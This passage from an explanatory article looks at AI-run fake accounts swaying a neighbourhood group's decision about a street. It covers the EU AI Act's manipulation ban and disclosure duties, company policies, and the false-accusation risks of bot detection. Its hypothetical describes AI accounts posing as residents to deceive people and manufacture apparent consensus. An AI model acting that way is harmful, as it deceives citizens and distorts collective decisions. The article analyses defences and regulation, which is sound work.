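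OpenAI can enforce a ban on misuse only once someone is using the model, whereas a capability threshold can delay the release. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. The changes reported then concerned security, monitoring and training. In September, OpenAI was still using the framework to classify its Astra model, according to its *Path to Astra*. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that in October the company also revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Under the revised version, models should help users make their own decisions, though OpenAI said current models don't yet fully follow it.

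OpenAI may still have to examine persuasion because it, like Google, has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess.

### What the law bans and requires

The EU's AI Act explicitly covers the manipulation of groups. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited certain AI systems that distort the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons". The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

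1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to them, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

In guidelines published that same month, the European Commission interpreted the ban as covering mainly physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, which wider harm to society may compound. To decide whether harm is significant, authorities should consider how severe, widespread and lasting it is and how vulnerable the people affected are. Ordinary lawful persuasion falls outside the ban.

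The ten accounts deceive people and may well change the group's decision, but a street that stays open to traffic is hard to describe as significant harm. The ban would apply much more clearly if the same accounts persuaded residents to ignore a flood evacuation. The harm condition therefore excludes most cases where the damage is to the fairness of the decision. But without the condition, officials could investigate ordinary campaigners whenever they thought a message was misleading.

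The Act's disclosure duties, in Article 50, require no proof of harm. They took effect on 2 August 2026, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt from the duties on users, so those duties are more likely to apply to a company running the ten accounts than to a neighbour acting on a personal grudge.

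None of this requires a chatbot to reveal who it works for. The EU's separate rules on political advertising require advertisers to name the sponsor, but they don't cover chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest them as a model.

The US Congress did not pass two labelling bills introduced in 2023, according to Stanford HAI. California passed a law in 2018 against using bots that hide what they are to deceive people about a sale or an election. It covers only websites and apps with at least 10 million monthly US visitors. A council's decision about a street is neither a sale nor an election, so in California the law would apply to the ten accounts only if the plan went to a public vote.

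### Ten accounts and a street

| Protection | Would it help the residents? | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting coordination | Probably not | Ten accounts that post once a day in different words |
| Proof of personhood | Yes, if the group or platform requires it | Rented credentials, and real residents posting AI's words |
| Independence cues | Perhaps | The difference between fakes and neighbours who share a source |
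| AI labels or disclosed instructions | Only if the operator complies | An operator who hides |
| Google's manipulation threshold | No | Harm on a local scale |
| OpenAI's ban on political manipulation | Yes, if the operator uses its models and gets caught | Models that run on the operator's own computers |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Probably not | Deception without significant harm |
| AI Act, Article 50 | On paper, for a company in the EU | An operator nobody can identify |

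OpenAI could spot the similar "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign because its operators used ChatGPT, but whoever runs these ten accounts may not use it. The platform has better evidence than the posts, such as when and from where the accounts joined. Software might also help. In the group chats studied by Yan and colleagues, it could usually identify the AI members when people could not, but it was trained on labelled examples from those same conversations, which a residents' group wouldn't have.

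The residents could also decide by voting on paper, by household, so that the ten accounts would have no votes however much they posted. The accounts could still persuade real members beforehand, or make them think that most of the street agreed, so it would help to hold the vote before anyone announces which side is winning.

### When the target is a real movement

Suppose instead that the ten accounts don't exist. A campaigner puts a leaflet with suggested wording for an objection through every door, and 60 residents write to the council within two days, some with ChatGPT's help. Their messages make the same points, and some read as if AI wrote them. A council that wanted the plan to go ahead could cite this and the timing as evidence of a fake campaign.

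Schroeder and colleagues warn that people may discredit real users by falsely accusing them of being bots. They also note that domestic politicians are often among the main sources of manipulation, so the people writing the rules may want to exempt themselves or punish platforms that host their critics. They consider state-run AI that responds to suspected swarms especially dangerous, because a government could use it to suppress dissent.

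Detecting coordination on social media can give the authorities more power. According to *A Synchronized Action Framework for Responsible Detection of Coordination on Social Media* (2021), governments and police have already used their power over social media to disrupt demonstrations, and a tool that reliably finds groups of people acting together would help them disrupt more. The paper recommends that people review what the software flags and correct its mistakes.

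Given the false-alarm rates on Telegram, a flag should lead to a closer look, not automatic removal. Schroeder and colleagues propose that companies promptly disclose when they flag an account and provide a way to deal with errors. Antonakaki and Ioannidis want anyone who uses such detectors to publish error rates for each political community, which would show whether one side was being wrongly flagged more often.

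The residents can avoid singling out opponents of the plan by checking members at random. If 10 of the 40 accounts are fake, a random check of eight has a 92% chance of including at least one. Someone could offer to meet those eight in person or confirm their addresses. A member who doesn't answer may just be busy, so the residents should not remove anyone for silence alone.
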